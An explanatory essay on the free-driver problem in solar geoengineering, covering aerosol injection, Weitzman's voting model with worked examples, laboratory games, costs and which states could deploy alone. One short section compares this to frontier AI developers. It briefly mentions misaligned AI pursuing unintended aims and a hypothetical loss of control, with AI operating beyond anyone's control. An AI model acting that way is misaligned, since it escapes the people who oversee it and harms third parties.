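# The free-driver problem: solar geoengineering and the unilateral deployment of advanced AI

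## What is a free driver, and how does it differ from a free rider?

A free driver is the actor who wants the most of something that affects everyone, and who can set its level without others' help or consent because acting is so cheap. Economists coined the term for solar geoengineering, the idea of deliberately reflecting a little sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. In *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018) describe the free driver as the country with the strongest incentive for cooling, which may be able to impose its choice on the rest of the world because costs are low. The name plays on an older term, the free rider, who enjoys a costly shared benefit while leaving others to provide it.

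### Free-riding and the trouble with cutting emissions

Both terms come from the economics of externalities. An externality is a harm to other people that the actor doesn't pay for, or a benefit to them that the actor isn't paid for. Carbon dioxide is the standard example. In *Playing God* (2012), the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the damage from one ton of it at $20 or more, and a round-trip flight across the United States emits about a ton per passenger. Airlines do not add $20 to the fare, so passengers do not pay for the damage their flights do to people all over the world.

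A stable climate is also a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. This makes free-riding tempting. Suppose, for illustration, that a country would suffer 5% of the world's climate damage and can cut a ton of emissions for $10. The cut would spare the world $20 of damage, so it is worth making. But the country would pay the whole $10 and get back only $1. It does better to wait for others to cut, and other countries have a similar incentive to wait.

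The record up to the mid-2000s fits this reasoning fairly well. Barrett (2007), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, noted that stabilizing atmospheric carbon dioxide would require cutting global emissions by 60–80%, but that emissions had risen by about 20% since governments adopted the UN climate convention. Barrett expected too few countries to join any serious effort and those that joined to cut too little. "Leakage", where polluting production moves to countries without limits, might cancel out even those cuts. Countries do still act to some extent despite the incentive to free-ride. Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, estimate that the world now spends 1.7% of its economic output on clean energy and that emissions will probably peak within a decade. Cuts still fall far short of what governments have pledged.

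### How particles in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet

The leading method of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry a gas, most likely sulfur dioxide, about 20 km up into the stratosphere, above nearly all weather. Over about a month, the gas would react with oxygen and then with water to form fine droplets of sulfuric acid. The droplets scatter sunlight, some of it back to space. Scattering around 1% of incoming sunlight would offset a good part of the warming from greenhouse gases.

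Sulfur pollution released near the ground already cools the planet somewhat, but it harms people's health and drops out of the air within days. At 20 km, the droplets stay up for more than a year and a half. Parson and Keith calculate that the same cooling therefore takes about a hundredth of the material.

A version of this happened naturally in June 1991, when Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, threw about 15 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, according to NASA's *Global Effects of Mount Pinatubo* (2001). Winds spread the resulting haze around the globe over the next two years. The cooling mechanism is well established, but the size of the effect is less certain. Barrett gives the usual figure of about 0.5 °C, NASA gives 0.6 °C, and the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's academy of sciences, gives a peak of only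 about 0.3 °C.

An eruption is also an imperfect guide to a deliberate programme. It is a single pulse that fades before the oceans can respond fully. A programme would have to keep injecting sulfur dioxide, and under steady injection the droplets grow larger, so they reflect less light and fall out sooner. The Royal Society estimates that holding the planet 1 °C cooler would take 8–16 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year, roughly the amount released by one Pinatubo eruption.

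Whoever ran such a programme could favour one broad band of latitude over another, but could not cool one country without also cooling its neighbours. Parson and Keith conclude that every nation would have a legitimate claim to take part in the decision. Like a public good, the cooling would reach everyone, but some people may not want it.

They might have good reasons. The particles would not reduce carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep acidifying. They would also speed up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. Total rainfall would drop, and a programme confined to one hemisphere could shift the tropical rain belts, with serious consequences for people far from the injection site. Climate models cannot yet reliably show which regions would end up worse off. Detecting the effect on a particular region could take decades, so if a country suffered a drought after the injections began,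 its government might never be able to prove or rule out that they caused it.

Stopping the injections is also hazardous. Because the droplets last only a year or two, an operator would have to replenish them for as long as greenhouse gases stayed high, possibly for a century or more. If the injections ended suddenly, at least half of the warming they had masked would return within a decade, and nearly all of it within about two. The Royal Society estimates that abruptly ending a programme that masked 0.4 °C or more would warm the planet faster than it has warmed in recent decades. Some ecosystems could not adapt that quickly and might collapse. A break of a few months to a year would probably do little harm if the injections then resumed.

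Solar geoengineering could also do good. Parson and Keith summarize model studies in which moderate use, spread evenly over both hemispheres, reduces extreme heat, extreme rainfall, tropical storms and sea-level rise, and worsens temperature or rainfall on less than 0.5% of the Earth's surface. One estimate in their review is that it would prevent roughly 100 times as many deaths from heat as it would cause through air pollution and ultraviolet light. These results depend strongly on deploying the particles gradually and evenly, which nobody can take for granted when one country acts alone.

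Governments could therefore look at the same evidence and want different things. Wagner and Weitzman remark that India's national security adviser would be failing at the job by not considering a little extra sulfur to protect the monsoon. But Russia, China and Canada would gain from gradual warming this century, according to an estimate Barrett cites.

### From Schelling to the free driver

Changing how much sunlight the planet reflects was the only response scientists considered when they first reported to a US president on climate change, in 1965. Its unusual economics got attention much later. In *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1996) pointed out that a project in the stratosphere would not depend on how populations behave, and would need neither national regulations nor universal participation. Governments would only have to agree on what to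 do, how much to do and who should pay. Schelling thought this would turn an exceedingly complicated regulatory problem into one of sharing costs, which countries already know how to handle. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, credits Schelling with being the first to say that low cost inverts the climate problem.

Schelling's tone was hopeful. He included "how much" in that short list as if it were just another item, but it is the one that has worried economists ever since.

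Barrett explained why, with very little algebra. Let $B_i$ be what country $i$ gains from cooling and $C$ the cost of the whole project. If even one country has

$$B_i > C,$$

then that country gains by paying for everything itself, and Barrett was "pretty sure" that somebody would try. If no single country gains enough, a group whose gains add up to more than $C$ could still go ahead together, although in that case doing nothing is a stable outcome too, since no member would start alone.

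A country that suffers 5% of the world's damages gets only 5% of the worldwide benefit, whether it cuts a ton of carbon or deploys geoengineering. That share is too small to cover the cost of cutting the ton, but geoengineering costs so little, by the estimates Barrett had, that the same share may cover it many times over. The condition also ignores losses in other countries, since $B_i$ counts only the gains of country $i$, so a project can meet it while leaving the world as a whole worse off.

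For this reason Barrett called the challenge one of governance, of who should decide. He compared two precedents. The first was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people had warned carried a remote possibility of planetary catastrophe. A safety study found no basis for the fear, and the 20 member states of the laboratory building it and four partner countries went ahead without consulting the rest of the world. The second was the last known stocks of smallpox virus, held in Atlanta and Moscow. The World Health Organization polled all its members on whether to destroy the stocks, and its assembly later agreed by acclamation to keep them temporarily for research. Barrett thought geoengineering was much closer to the collider, because no institution existed to decide what a country may do.

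The name arrived in October 2012 with Wagner and Weitzman's essay in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The "free" in "free driver", they explained, refers to the price as seen by those doing the geoengineering. Everyone else could face a much larger bill. Weitzman later called greenhouse gas emissions the "mother of all externalities" and geoengineering the father, and described the two as near opposites:

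- Free-riding: the action is costly for whoever takes it and benefits everyone, so the world gets too little of it.
- Free-driving: the action is cheap for whoever takes it and alters conditions for everyone, so the world gets too much of it.

"Too much" cooling means more than the amount that would be best for all countries combined, counting both gains and losses. Some cooling could still be beneficial overall. If every country wanted the same amount, the one that paid for it would be doing the others a favour. The problem arises when countries disagree about the right amount and the one that wants the most can act alone.

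A free driver does not have to be reckless or hostile, either. Weitzman imagines a government whose country faces flooding or failing harvests, and which is under too much pressure at home to wait for emission cuts to work. The same government may well have been a free rider for years. Its own weak cuts, along with everyone else's, would be part of the reason it now feels it has to use sulfur.

The two problems also require different kinds of agreement. To overcome free-riding, countries have to divide up expensive work and make sure each does its part. For geoengineering, Wagner and Weitzman write, the task is "to coordinate international inaction" while governments work out what to do. Holding back costs little money, but it works only if every capable actor does it.

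### The question about AI

Advanced AI means AI at or beyond the level of today's strongest models, including possible systems that exceed humans at most tasks. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable models of their time. They train a model on large amounts of data and on feedback about its answers, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and it can learn aims they did not intend. A system that pursues such aims is misaligned. Misalignment can happen because the developers specified the wrong purpose, or because they specified the right one and training produced something else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates research on defining a system's purpose from research on checking that the finished system works as specified.

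A failure of this kind could harm people other than the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) assesses several risks, including loss of control, a so far hypothetical situation that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. Regaining control could be expensive, or worse. Software crosses borders easily, and the people harmed might never have used the product, held shares in the company or voted in the country that hosts it. The developer would collect the revenue from success but bear only a small part of the losses from a disaster, which makes the risk an externality, like the air passenger's ton of carbon. It is harder to say whether the developer is also a free driver. A frontier model is not obviously cheap, several developers are trying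 to build much the same thing at once, and none of them sets a level of AI for the whole world in the way that a fleet of aircraft might set its temperature.

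## How does the free-driver model work?

Weitzman set out a formal model of the free-driver problem in 2015. The model leaves out almost everything about solar geoengineering except how much of it each nation wants. This makes it unrealistic, as Weitzman admitted, but also makes it easy to see why things go wrong and what would have to change to improve them.

### What each nation wants

Weitzman coined the word "gob" for something, such as cooling, that can be good or bad depending on who gets it and how much. One degree of cooling might be a relief in a hot country and a nuisance in a cold one, and even the hot country could end up with too much. A gob differs from a public good, such as police protection, which almost everyone wants more of, and from a public bad, such as pollution, which almost everyone wants less of.

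Suppose nation $i$ would most like the level $x_i$, and that the whole world gets the same actual level, $y$. Each citizen of that nation then suffers a loss of

$$L_i(y)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,(y-x_i) & \text{if } y\ge x_i\\[2pt](1-\lambda)\,(x_i-y) & \text{if } y<x_i\end{cases}$$

Each unit of cooling above the nation's preferred level $x_i$ adds $\lambda$ to each citizen's loss, and each unit below it adds $1-\lambda$. On a graph, the loss is a V with its point at $x_i$, and $\lambda$ determines how much steeper one arm is than the other.

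Weitzman borrowed this asymmetry from the courts, where convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. Weitzman thought too much geoengineering was similarly worse than too little, and so took $\lambda$ to be greater than 1/2. In a short conference talk, *Thinking about SG*, Weitzman (2018) used 3/4 as the main example, which makes an excess three times as bad as an equal shortfall. Weitzman reasoned that adding sulfur dioxide moves the world towards a riskier and less familiar state, while removing it moves the world back towards a known one.

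The value 3/4 is a judgment that Weitzman called somewhat arbitrary. He accepted that in some scenarios too little geoengineering could be a worse mistake than too much.

### Why the highest preference wins

Now suppose that cooling costs nothing to produce, that any nation can add to it, and that nobody can remove what others have added. At any level below the highest $x_i$, the nation with that preference still wants more and can have it for free, so it adds more. The others may already think there is too much, but all they can do is add nothing themselves. The level stops rising only when the keenest nation is satisfied:

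$$\tilde{y}=\max_i x_i$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no nation could do better by changing only its own choice. The number of nations that want less cooling makes no difference. If 199 countries wanted 0.2 °C of cooling and one wanted 2.0 °C, the world would get 2.0 °C.

### The level that would be best overall

To find the best level, Weitzman adds up every person's loss and looks for the smallest total. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the world's people who want $y$ or less, and imagine raising the level slightly. The people in that share already have as much as they want, so each of them loses $\lambda$ per unit. The remaining people, a share of $1-F(y)$, want more, so each of them gains $1-\lambda$ per unit. On average, the loss per person changes by

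$$\lambda F(y)-(1-\lambda)\bigl(1-F(y)\bigr)=F(y)-(1-\lambda)$$

for each unit of extra cooling. While this is negative, more cooling helps overall. The best level, $y^*$, is therefore the one at which $F(y)$ reaches $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=3/4$, cooling should increase until a quarter of the world's people have as much as they want, and then stop. A vote that required a three-quarters majority for any increase would settle on the same level. If excess and shortfall were equally bad, $y^*$ would be the median preference.

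The free driver's choice is therefore best for the world only if at least three quarters of people want that much cooling. If at least a quarter want none, doing nothing is best.

### Five nations

In this example, five nations with equal populations, A to E, want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0 °C of cooling, and $\lambda$ is 3/4. The table gives each nation's loss at three possible levels of cooling, counting each nation as one person.

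| Nation | Cooling it wants | Loss with no cooling | Loss at 0.2 °C | Loss at 2.0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 °C | 0 | 0.150 | 1.500 |
| B | 0.2 °C | 0.050 | 0 | 1.350 |
| C | 0.5 °C | 0.125 | 0.075 | 1.125 |
| D | 0.8 °C | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.900 |
| E | 2.0 °C | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.875 | 0.825 | 4.875 |

E is the free driver and sets the level at 2.0 °C, for a total loss of 4.875. The total loss is lowest at 0.2 °C. As the level rises from zero to 0.2 °C, A loses 0.75 per degree and the other four gain 0.25 each, or 1.0 together, so the total loss falls slightly. Beyond 0.2 °C, A and B together lose 1.5 per degree, while C, D and E together gain only 0.75.

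A complete ban on cooling would leave these nations with a loss of 0.875, slightly more than the 0.825 at the best level, while the loss from free driving is more than five times as large as either. If E wanted 3.0 °C of cooling instead of 2.0 °C, the loss from free driving would rise to 7.875, but the best level would still be 0.2 °C, because it depends on how many people want more cooling, not on how much more they want.

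The results also depend on $\lambda$. If too little cooling were three times as bad as too much, the best level would be 0.8 °C. The free driver would still overshoot that level, but by less, and the world would now be better off with the free driver than with no cooling.

### When free driving beats doing nothing

Even with $\lambda$ at 3/4, free driving can be better than inaction. Suppose the five nations want 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 2.0 °C of cooling. The free driver again sets 2.0 °C, but the total loss is now 1.05, compared with 2.15 for no cooling and 0.25 for the best level, 1.6 °C. Weitzman allows for cases like this in a footnote, although in the main text he describes everyone except the free driver as a loser. The other nations lose only relative to the level each would have chosen. In this example, no nation is worse off at 2.0 °C than with no cooling, and the nation that wants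 1.5 °C does equally badly either way.

Comparing the two total losses gives a simple rule. Free driving beats inaction when

$$\bar{x}>\lambda\,x_{\max},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average preferred level and $x_{\max}$ is the free driver's. In the first example the average is 0.7 °C, well below the threshold of 1.5 °C. In the second it is 1.72 °C. A free driver is therefore most dangerous when its preference is far from everyone else's. If most countries want nearly as much cooling as it does, forbidding all cooling could do more harm than letting it go ahead.

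Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, used a much more detailed model of the world economy to compare outcomes with and without geoengineering. In their main scenario, geoengineering begins once a country badly hurt by warming can credibly threaten to start alone. They gave the programme a 0.5% chance each year of stopping for good, and assumed that a sudden stop would permanently reduce productivity, by up to 12.5% at a carbon dioxide concentration of 800 parts per million. The world was still better off with geoengineering across a range of assumptions. It could be worse off if a sudden stop was very likely and did great damage even at moderate concentrations.

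Among the starting rules Hartzmark and Shue tried, the best was to begin at once and prevent all further warming, so a country that waited until it was desperate would be acting too late. But they take the standpoint of a single planner for the whole world, so their result is better evidence about whether to cool the planet than about what happens when nations disagree over how much to cool it.

### The four conditions

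Weitzman's result requires four things to be true:

- One actor can raise the level at almost no cost to itself.
- Nobody can escape the effect.
- The actors want different levels.
- Other actors cannot undo what the free driver has done.

The shape of the loss determines how low the cost has to be. With Weitzman's V-shaped loss, each unit of cooling is worth the same to the free driver until cooling reaches its preferred level, so it cools to that level as long as a unit costs less than it is worth.

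Heyen and colleagues used a smoother loss that grows with the square of the distance from the preferred temperature, along with a cost that grows with the square of a country's own effort. Under these assumptions, each further step towards a country's goal brings less benefit and costs more, so the country stops short. Suppose one country wants 2.0 °C of cooling and that, in their formulas, losses from the wrong temperature weigh four times as much as costs. Acting alone, it would stop at 1.6 °C. A neighbour that wanted only 0.8 °C would get too much cooling, which is free driving. But a neighbour that wanted 1.8 °C would find 1.6 °C too little and add some cooling of its own. Each country would then free-ride on the other's effort, and together they would produce about 1.69 °C, less than either wants.

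So the same technology can produce either problem. Heyen and colleagues found that free driving occurs only when countries' preferences are far enough apart. As the cost falls towards zero, smaller differences are enough to cause it.

The second condition rules out any effect that people can opt out of. If countries that disliked the cooling could shield themselves from it, the country that wanted the most cooling could go ahead without imposing it on them.

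Countries could easily prefer different amounts of cooling because they start from different climates. Heyen and colleagues describe two countries that both do best at an average temperature of 13 °C, close to where one study found that economic growth peaks. Before industrialization, one averaged 16 °C and the other 10 °C. After 3 °C of warming, the hot country would like 6 °C of cooling and the cold one would like none. Some economists also use "free driving" for any cooling beyond the best level, even when all countries want the same temperature. This excess can occur because the country doing the cooling ignores the side effects on others.

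The fourth condition is that a free driver can stop its own programme but its opponents cannot make it do so. Weitzman also assumed that they would find it difficult to reverse the cooling. If reversal were free and easy, the country that wanted the most cooling would no longer set the level. In the five-nation example, E would push the level up, A would push it back down, and no level would satisfy everyone enough to end the struggle. Weitzman calls this anarchy with an undefined outcome. Costly counter-measures can lead to more definite results. Lehmann (2022), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, criticizes Weitzman's game for leaving out such counter-measures and sanctions.

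### The prediction in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) turned the model into a game, which paid student volunteers played in groups of six two-person teams. In each group, two teams had a target of 2 units of total "production", two had a target of 6 and two had a target of 10. The instructions didn't mention the climate. Each unit cost the team that produced it 4 tokens, and each team lost 10 tokens for every unit the group's total was above or below its target. Because the penalties for too much and too little were equal, the best total for the group as a whole was the median target, 6. The model predicted a total of 10, and the groups averaged 9.8. The teams with a target of 10 produced 86% of the units.

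In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar game with 192 students in Wyoming, who played individually in groups of three and changed partners every round. The average total was 10.01, but the player who wanted 10 supplied only 64% of it. The others should have contributed nothing, yet even those who wanted a total of only 2 produced 1.21 units on average. These contributions barely changed the outcome, since the free driver only had to make up the difference. When the researchers gave players unequal budgets, the average total fell to 9.15, still far above 6.

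These experiments are good evidence that people will free-drive when they benefit from it. But the researchers assigned the players' preferences and costs, so the results cannot show whether real governments face similar incentives.

### What if some nations have more at stake?

Weitzman gives everyone the same $\lambda$, so a degree too little hurts a person in one country as much as a person in another. He called this a very strong assumption and defended it mainly because it produces a clear result.

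The free-driver model is probably wrong in an important way. *Exploration of the interactions between mitigation and solar radiation management* (Tavoni, 2018) also found that countries acting separately would cool the planet too much. But the regions that did the cooling were those that climate change hurt most, and the poor countries among them still suffered most of the remaining damage. The free driver may want more cooling because each degree of warming does it more harm.

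If each missing degree hurt E ten times as much in the first five-nation example, the best level would rise from 0.2 °C to 0.8 °C. The loss from free driving would still be 4.875, because E gets exactly the cooling it wants, but the loss from doing nothing would rise from 0.875 to 5.375. Free driving would then be better than inaction, even though no country's preferred level had changed. Judging a free driver therefore requires knowing both how much cooling each country wants and how badly it needs it.

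Heyen et al. and Lehmann square the losses, which also makes large misses count for more. Leaving out costs, the best level for the five nations is then their average preference, 0.7 °C. E still overshoots by a wide margin, so the tendency to do too much does not depend on the V shape, although the exact best level does.

The efficient amount of cooling also depends on how much weight each country's losses get. Weitzman suggests weighting countries by population. In *Who turns the global thermostat and by how much?* (2020), Rickels, Quaas and colleagues weighted places by economic output instead. The efficient amount of cooling then depended more on which regions grew richer than on how climate change affected each region. If hot, poor countries grow quickly, more cooling becomes "efficient" partly because they have more output to protect.

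Unequal stakes could also reduce the free driver's power. Rickels, Quaas and colleagues estimated in *Turning the Global Thermostat* that some countries would gain a lot from setting their preferred level of cooling, but that many would gain too little to make acting alone worthwhile. Several others had strong reasons to join coalitions to prevent too much cooling. They thought the likely result was a coalition that set a level close to the efficient one. That is much more hopeful than Weitzman's outcome, but it requires the coalition to have some way of stopping a country that wants more cooling, which Weitzman's model doesn't include.

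### More than one dial

Weitzman compares the decision to turning a single knob, the amount of sulfur dioxide injected each year. Real governments would also care about rainfall, and one knob cannot set both rainfall and temperature. When Rickels and colleagues included both in their 2020 model, the effect on rainfall limited how close the world could get to the best temperature.

Since a programme could favour some latitudes, countries could also disagree about where to cool most. Suppose one country wants more cooling in the Arctic and another wants more in the tropics. Their preferences can't be ranked from least to most cooling, so the rule that the highest preference wins no longer applies. A single actor might still impose its choice on everyone, but the model could not predict which one.

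Finus and Furini (2022) point out that Weitzman's model leaves out how geoengineering interacts with other climate measures. Deeper emission cuts, for example, could restrain a future free driver by leaving it less warming to counteract, but they would take many years to work and would run into the free-rider problem.

### Why not pay the free driver to stop?

Weitzman also assumes that countries do not pay each other to act differently. In the first five-nation example, the nations would have much to gain from such payments, provided their losses can be measured in money. Moving from 2.0 °C to 0.2 °C would increase E's loss by 0.45 and reduce the other four nations' combined losses by 4.5. Nation A's loss alone would fall by 1.35, three times the compensation E would need.

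Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested this by adding payments to the laboratory game. A team could offer another team tokens for keeping its production to a certain amount, and the software enforced the deal. In theory, these deals could achieve the best total of 6. When teams in groups of six could make any offer to anyone, the average total fell only from 9.8 to 9.5, which could easily have been chance. It fell to 8.2 when the researchers limited the offers to a short menu and made the teams that wanted 10 accept or refuse them jointly. A comparison with two-team games suggested that the drop came from the short menu.

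Many offers would not have benefited both sides, and teams rejected some that would have. With the short menu, payments went through 48% of the time between two teams but only 28% in groups of six. In the larger groups, no single team could afford to buy off both teams that wanted 10, so at least two had to pay. Countries trying to pay off a real free driver could have the same trouble, since each would be tempted to free-ride on the others' payments.

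## Could one country or company cool the planet alone?

The free-driver model assumes that cooling the planet costs almost nothing. Published estimates for stratospheric aerosol injection vary from about $2 billion to $100 billion a year, mainly because they cover different amounts of cooling. A free driver would also need suitable aircraft, which nobody has built yet, and might have to keep flying them for decades while other governments objected.

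### What the cooling would cost

Weitzman put the cost at about $8 billion a year. The figure probably comes from *Cost Analysis of Stratospheric Albedo Modification Delivery Systems* (McClellan, Keith and Apt, 2012), which considered lifting 1 million or 5 million tons of material a year and prominently featured modified business jets. Smith and Wagner (*Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, 2018) checked with the manufacturers, who confirmed that the jets cannot fly above about 16 km, well short of the 20 km needed. NASA's research aircraft can fly that high but carry only about a ton.

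Smith and Wagner therefore designed a new aircraft with help from aerospace companies. It would weigh about as much as a large single-aisle airliner, with roughly double the wing area and double the thrust, and carry 25 tons of molten sulfur. Burning the sulfur on board would turn it into sulfur dioxide, so the aircraft would have to lift only half the weight. Development would cost less than $2 billion for the airframe and another $350 million for the engines, according to Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?*

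Their hypothetical programme releases 0.2 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 2033 and increases the annual release by 0.2 million tons each year. In year 15 it releases 3 million tons and keeps the planet 0.3 °C cooler. The programme costs an average of $2.25 billion a year for an average cooling of 0.16 °C, or about $14 billion a year per degree.

*The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith, 2020) estimates that much longer programmes would cost about $18 billion a year per degree of cooling, in 2020 dollars. Total costs varied tenfold between the cheapest and the most expensive scenario, but the cost per degree hardly changed. Most of the apparent rise from $2 billion to $18 billion therefore comes from a difference in the amount of cooling. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) gives a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars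 a year for a large programme, but this figure comes from Smith's 2020 paper, so it is not independent support.

The true cost could be higher. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection*, a 2014 conference paper, warned that the published estimates were few and prone to optimism. It found that reducing the energy the Earth absorbs by 2 watts per square metre could cost as much as $100 billion a year. That is about 1.6 °C of cooling by Smith and Wagner's conversion, which puts the upper estimate at more than $60 billion per degree. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) proposes using engineered particles instead of sulfur, with about 500 aircraft delivering 10 million tons a year for at most a few dollars per kilogram. That price is a target for a system nobody has built, but at $3 per kilogram, the bill would be $30 billion a year for roughly 2 °C of cooling.

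Whether $18 billion a year is "free" depends on who is paying. It equals about 2% of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2023 and 7% of what China spent. A country with an economy of $100 billion would have to spend 18% of its output. Smith concluded that only countries with large economies, or coalitions that include one, could pay for a programme with a substantial effect on the climate.

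These direct costs leave out the harm to other countries, which a free driver ignores anyway, and how those countries might respond. They also recur every year. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) reports four climate scientists' warning that geoengineering would be extremely expensive, and at Smith's price a century of cooling by 1 °C would cost $1.8 trillion. But the government that started the programme would pay for only the first few years, so the total cost might not deter it much.

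### Who could build and fly the fleet?

Horton and colleagues asked which countries could, without substantial help, cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050 compared with a world without geoengineering. They call this a "PLUS" (planetary, large-scale, uninterrupted and speedy) deployment. It would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C per decade, more than twice as fast as the world is now warming. They do not think anyone should do this, but they chose to study it because some influential commentators are contemplating something similar and because it is the most extreme deployment they consider politically realistic.

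The programme would need 1 million to 10 million tons of sulfur a year and a fleet of from under a hundred to several hundred aircraft. Few companies can design large airframes, or engines that keep burning in such thin air. Horton and colleagues looked at where those companies are located and concluded that ten countries could probably develop the fleet: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil.

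Many other countries could pay for a small programme. Wagner told Physics World that dozens could fund the one in the 2018 study. But they would have to buy the aircraft, and aerospace companies depend so heavily on their home governments that they would be very unlikely to develop the planes without at least tacit government approval. A billionaire acting alone would face the same obstacle, even with enough money. Horton and colleagues think the wealthiest individuals might be able to afford a large programme, while Smith thought in 2020 that they could not.

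The fleet would also need bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Six of the ten countries have access to such bases now, although Russia's access depends partly on the fate of its airbase in Syria. India may be close enough to the equator to manage. Germany, Japan and Canada have no suitable bases but might be able to negotiate for some, so Horton and colleagues treat the need for bases as a minor obstacle.

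A scheme to cool only the polar regions could require several countries to cooperate. Wake Smith described one in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). Planes would fly from airports such as Stockholm, St. Petersburg and Anchorage, all of which would have to double in size, and from two new airports in Chile and Argentina. No single country controls all those places, so any country attempting this scheme would need partners. Smith estimated that the airports would cost about $15 billion before any flights began.

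### Who could ignore the objections?

To cool the planet alone, a government must be able to fly the aircraft and keep other countries from stopping it. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China are powerful enough to carry out a PLUS deployment against strong opposition, and that either could stop the other eight from doing so.

Horton and colleagues use India as an example. If India went ahead while both superpowers objected, China could cut off the ingredients that India's large pharmaceutical industry relies on. India's armed forces depend on Russian equipment and spare parts, and Russia increasingly depends on China. Either superpower could also attack India's digital infrastructure. They think this kind of pressure would almost certainly be enough to stop India.

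If the United States and China both supported a deployment, it would probably happen. If they disagreed, Horton and colleagues think the outcome would be impossible to predict and could be very dangerous. If neither cared much, the other capable countries would be freer to act.

Their evidence from three Cold War disputes is mixed. The Antarctic dispute fits the argument well. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted scientific research there to continue. Argentina, Chile and Australia had resisted a compromise over their territorial claims, but gave way once both superpowers accepted it.

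Nuclear testing fits less well. In 1963 the superpowers and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join, and did not switch to underground tests until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Horton and colleagues count this as a success for superpower opposition. It did eventually succeed, but it took 11 years with France and 17 with China, and the United States seems to have helped both countries with the technology for testing underground. A country that defied objections to geoengineering for that long could noticeably change the climate. Even Smith and Wagner's modest programme would cool the planet by 0.3 °C in 15 years.

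The third dispute was over Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt by launching needles in the opposite direction. The United States went ahead in 1963 anyway, and the Soviet Union responded with a letter to the United Nations. So a superpower can sometimes act despite the other's objections. But the stakes in this case were low, because the needles would burn up within a few years.

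Horton and colleagues call their conclusions provisional. They assume the United States and China will remain far ahead of everyone else until at least 2050, but accept that new technology might let other actors build suitable aircraft. They also do not know what either superpower wants, since neither had an official position on solar geoengineering when they wrote the paper.

Their most important caveat is that all ten countries could begin a smaller programme, which might alarm the superpowers less and which its operator could defend as causing no significant harm abroad. The first year of Smith and Wagner's programme requires only eight aircraft. At their early price of $1,500 a ton, it would cost about $300 million, excluding the cost of developing the aircraft. It would cool the planet by just 0.02 °C, but Horton and colleagues think that starting could change how governments see solar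 geoengineering, making later deployments easier or harder.

These limits change the prediction of the free-driver model. The highest preference no longer wins automatically, because the country that holds it may have no fleet. If $K$ is the set of countries able to act, the level becomes

$$\tilde{y}=\max_{i\in K}x_i$$

Suppose that only nations B and D in the first five-nation example could deploy. D would set the cooling at 0.8 °C, rather than E's 2.0 °C. The total loss would fall from 4.875 to 1.575, which is still more than the 0.875 with no cooling. The limits may also exclude the countries with the most at stake. Horton and colleagues point out that the countries that did least to cause climate change, and will suffer most from it, would have little say over a PLUS deployment.

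### Would a lone programme last?

A large programme could not stay secret. The one Smith and Wagner describe involves about 4,000 flights in its first year and more than 60,000 a year by the end, all by airliner-sized aircraft at unusual altitudes. Smith told Physics World that other countries would notice and could then deter it.

Joshua Horton argued in 2011 that fears of a lone geoengineer were exaggerated. In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) quote his view that a "logic of multilateralism" governs stratospheric aerosol injection. They accept that one powerful state could conceivably act alone, but doubt that its programme would survive politically for the decades it would need. Supply failures, grounded aircraft or a political crisis could interrupt the injections in that time, and a country acting alone would have no partners to keep the flights going.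 Three of the four people who wrote the paper work for Stardust, a company that hopes to sell geoengineering technology to governments, so they have a commercial interest in the cooperation they predict.

The argument also gives better reason to think that a lone programme might fail than that nobody would start one. A government facing failed harvests may not consider whether its successors will still be flying the aircraft in 40 years. If it started alone and then had to stop, the planet could warm rapidly.

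### Could many small balloons do the same job?

Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, describe a way to cool the planet without a fleet of aircraft. Environmental groups or private individuals might launch large numbers of small high-altitude balloons, perhaps with a government's tolerance or secret support. Reynolds and Wagner consider this technically possible and economically feasible. They also think it could be prohibitively expensive for states to control, since thousands of scattered launch sites are harder to close than a few airbases.

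The cost of balloons makes it hard to believe they could cool the planet by much. Wagner's own earlier study with Smith estimated that balloons would cost about $40,000 per ton of material, around 28 times as much as purpose-built aircraft. At that price, cooling the planet by 0.3 °C would cost $120 billion a year. Even 0.01 °C would take 100,000 tons of sulfur dioxide and $4 billion a year. With a kilogram per balloon, that is 100 million launches a year. Balloons could still cause a diplomatic crisis long before they had any measurable effect on temperature, especially if nobody could tell whether a government was behind them.

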